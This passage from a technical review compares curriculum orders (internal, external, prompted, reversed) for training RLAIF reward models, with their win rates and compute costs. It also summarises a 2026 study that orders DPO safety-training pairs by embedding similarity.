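The labels in the first three stages are free, but their accuracy depends on how well the model follows the instructions. When GPT-4o checked the kinds of pairs in stages 2 and 3, it preferred the supposedly worse response in 11 to 15 percent of Gemma's pairs, 4 to 9 percent of LLaMA's and 1 to 3 percent of Qwen's. A developer with a small model therefore gets a noticeable share of wrong labels even in the stages meant to be clean.

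Lin and colleagues also gave these mixed pairs to the three scorers and let each produce its own order. These are averages over the three models and three tasks, calculated from the published win rates:

| Order | Random pairs (%) | Mixed pairs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No curriculum | 87.3 | not reported |
| Internal | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| External | 88.4 | 91.0 |
| Implicit | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| Built in by prompting | does not apply | 93.4 |

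On the mixed pairs, internal ordering beat external ordering in eight of nine cases, all but summarization with Gemma. The average lead was again 1.8 points. Switching from random to mixed pairs added about 2.5 points under each of the three orders, so the choice of data mattered slightly more than the choice between the internal and external scorer.

The prompted order beats internal ordering in six cases, ties in one and loses in two. Its average lead of 0.7 points is too small to show that it ranks difficulty better, but the results do show that a rough order known in advance can match one that requires repeated scoring.

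RLCD, a method that trains only on easy pairs like those in stage 1, averaged 85.4 percent, almost 2 points below conventional RLAIF. Harder pairs thus seem to help reward models, as they did in the Gemma experiments by Qi and colleagues.

### Reversing the order

To see whether the sequence matters, Lin and colleagues trained on the same four stages in reverse, and also with the stages shuffled. The table averages the win rates over the three tasks:

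| Training order | Gemma 2B (%) | LLaMA 8B (%) | Qwen 32B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to hard | 91.0 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| Stages shuffled | 84.0 | 86.0 | 89.7 |
| Hard to easy | 79.3 | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| Conventional RLAIF, random pairs | 83.0 | 87.7 | 91.3 |

Reversing the stages lowers the win rate by 7 to 12 points, which is several times the difference between internal and external ordering. The reversed curriculum does worse than conventional RLAIF with every model on every task. These runs have no published spreads, but effects of this size are unlikely to be noise.

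The drop in the reversed order could come from the kind of text that training ends on, even if difficulty played no part. Stage 4 contains the hardest pairs, but it also contains the only pairs in which both responses are ordinary, like those the policy will write during reinforcement learning. A reward model trained from easy to hard therefore finishes on the kind of text it will soon have to score, while one trained in the reversed order finishes on text written under instructions to be very good or very bad.

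The curricula on randomly sampled pairs avoid this problem because all the responses in them are ordinary. On those pairs, internal ordering gained 2.9 points over the baseline, which is probably a better estimate of how much ordering by difficulty helps. Training on the same pairs in the reverse of the internal order would test this properly.

Two other designs did worse than the four stages. One mixes stage 1 and stage 4 pairs, with no pairs of medium difficulty, and raises the share of stage 4 pairs step by step. It averaged 88.2 percent over the three models. The other has the model write a better and a worse version of an ordinary response, and averaged 90.2 percent. Lin and colleagues suspect that the rewritten responses are too similar to give the reward model enough variety.

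The easy-to-hard curriculum did not make the policies worse at other tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, conventional RLAIF lowered the three models' scores by 1.4 to 1.6 points, while Curriculum-RLAIF raised them by 0.1 to 1.8. Curriculum-RLAIF also raised their GSM8K scores by up to 0.9 points. Selective DPO, which drops the hard pairs, lowered scores on GSM8K.

### What each order costs

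Internal ordering with four stages takes 2.25 scoring passes over the data, against one for an outside model. For $K$ equal stages, the number of passes is

$$\sum_{j=2}^{K} \frac{j}{K} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{K(K+1)}{2} - 1\right) = \frac{K+1}{2} - \frac{1}{K}.$$

To compare models of different sizes, count one pass by a model with a billion parameters as one unit:

| Scoring model | Passes | Units |
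|---|---:|---:|
| Internal, 2 billion parameters | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Internal, 8 billion | 2.25 | 18 |
| Internal, 32 billion | 2.25 | 72 |
| External, TextEval, 70 billion | 1 | 70 |
| None, order built in by prompting | 0 | 0 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, internal ordering took less compute than external ordering and gave a higher win rate on all three tasks. It took slightly more compute than external ordering with the 32-billion-parameter model.

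Each extra stage adds about half a pass, so the exponential growth that Lin and colleagues warn of occurs only if every refinement doubles the number of stages. With that doubling, 4, 8, 16 and 32 stages take 2.25, 4.4, 8.4 and 16.5 passes, respectively. An 8-billion-parameter model could use up to 16 stages, at 67.5 units, and still need less compute than a single pass by TextEval.

These units assume that a pass takes the same computation per parameter for both kinds of scorer. TextEval is a generative model, so it may have to write out its ratings, which would take more computation than reading a score from a scalar model. But a developer with a fixed dataset can reuse an outside model's scores. Training all three reward models with internal ordering takes 94.5 units, while one 70-unit pass by TextEval could serve all three if they used the same responses.

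Labelling takes more compute than this comparison suggests. Conventional RLAIF has LLaMA-3.3-70B label every pair, which takes at least 70 units. With the mixed pairs, it labels only a quarter of all pairs, which takes 17.5 units. That saves 52.5 units, about as much as replacing TextEval with an 8-billion-parameter internal scorer would. The actual saving is larger because the labeller writes out its reasons before each verdict and judges each pair twice, once in each response order.

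Some datasets already include a rating for each response. Pang and colleagues point out that sorting by these ratings takes no extra computation, unlike sorting by the DPO loss. But the developer then depends on the model that gave the ratings, as with any external signal.

### A safety curriculum from 2026

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested another order based on a signal from the model in training, this time for DPO. Their experiment tests whether such a signal helps with different models and a different training method from those above, but they did not compare their order with one from an outside reward model.

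Their models were versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. For each prompt, the untrained model writes its own answer $\hat y$, and a small text encoder turns that answer and the pair's two responses into vectors $e$. The difficulty signal compares how close the vectors are:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_l}).$$

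If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.2 and the pair comes fairly early. If the margin is negative, the model's current answer is closer to the unsafe response, and the pair comes late. The signal needs only an answer from the untrained model, so it avoids the cold start of the implicit margin. But it measures resemblance, so a refusal and a harmful answer that share most of their words may get nearly the same similarity scores.

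On three sets of harmful prompts unlike the training data, ordinary DPO had an average harmful response rate of 23.5 percent. Sorting the same pairs from easy to hard, with no other change, lowered it to 19.3 percent. The full method, Staged-Competence, lowered it to 9.9 percent. It divides the sorted pairs into three stages, replaces the reference model after each, and within each stage draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows. Sorting alone therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement. The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair, because easier pairs enter it earlier.

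Kumar and colleagues had first used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Few mislabeled pairs should remain after that, so the benefit probably doesn't come from postponing them. This matters for Lin and colleagues' results too, because they attribute the value of easy pairs partly to cleaner labels.

The two papers differ on how the benefit changes with model size. Lin and colleagues found that the average gain from internal ordering on random pairs fell from 4.7 points with Gemma to 2.3 with LLaMA and 1.7 with Qwen, whose baseline left less room to improve. Kumar and colleagues found that the advantage of Staged-Competence over ordinary DPO grew from 1.6 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 13 points at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. They ran each comparison only once, and the advantage grew mostly because ordinary DPO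 left the larger models less safe.
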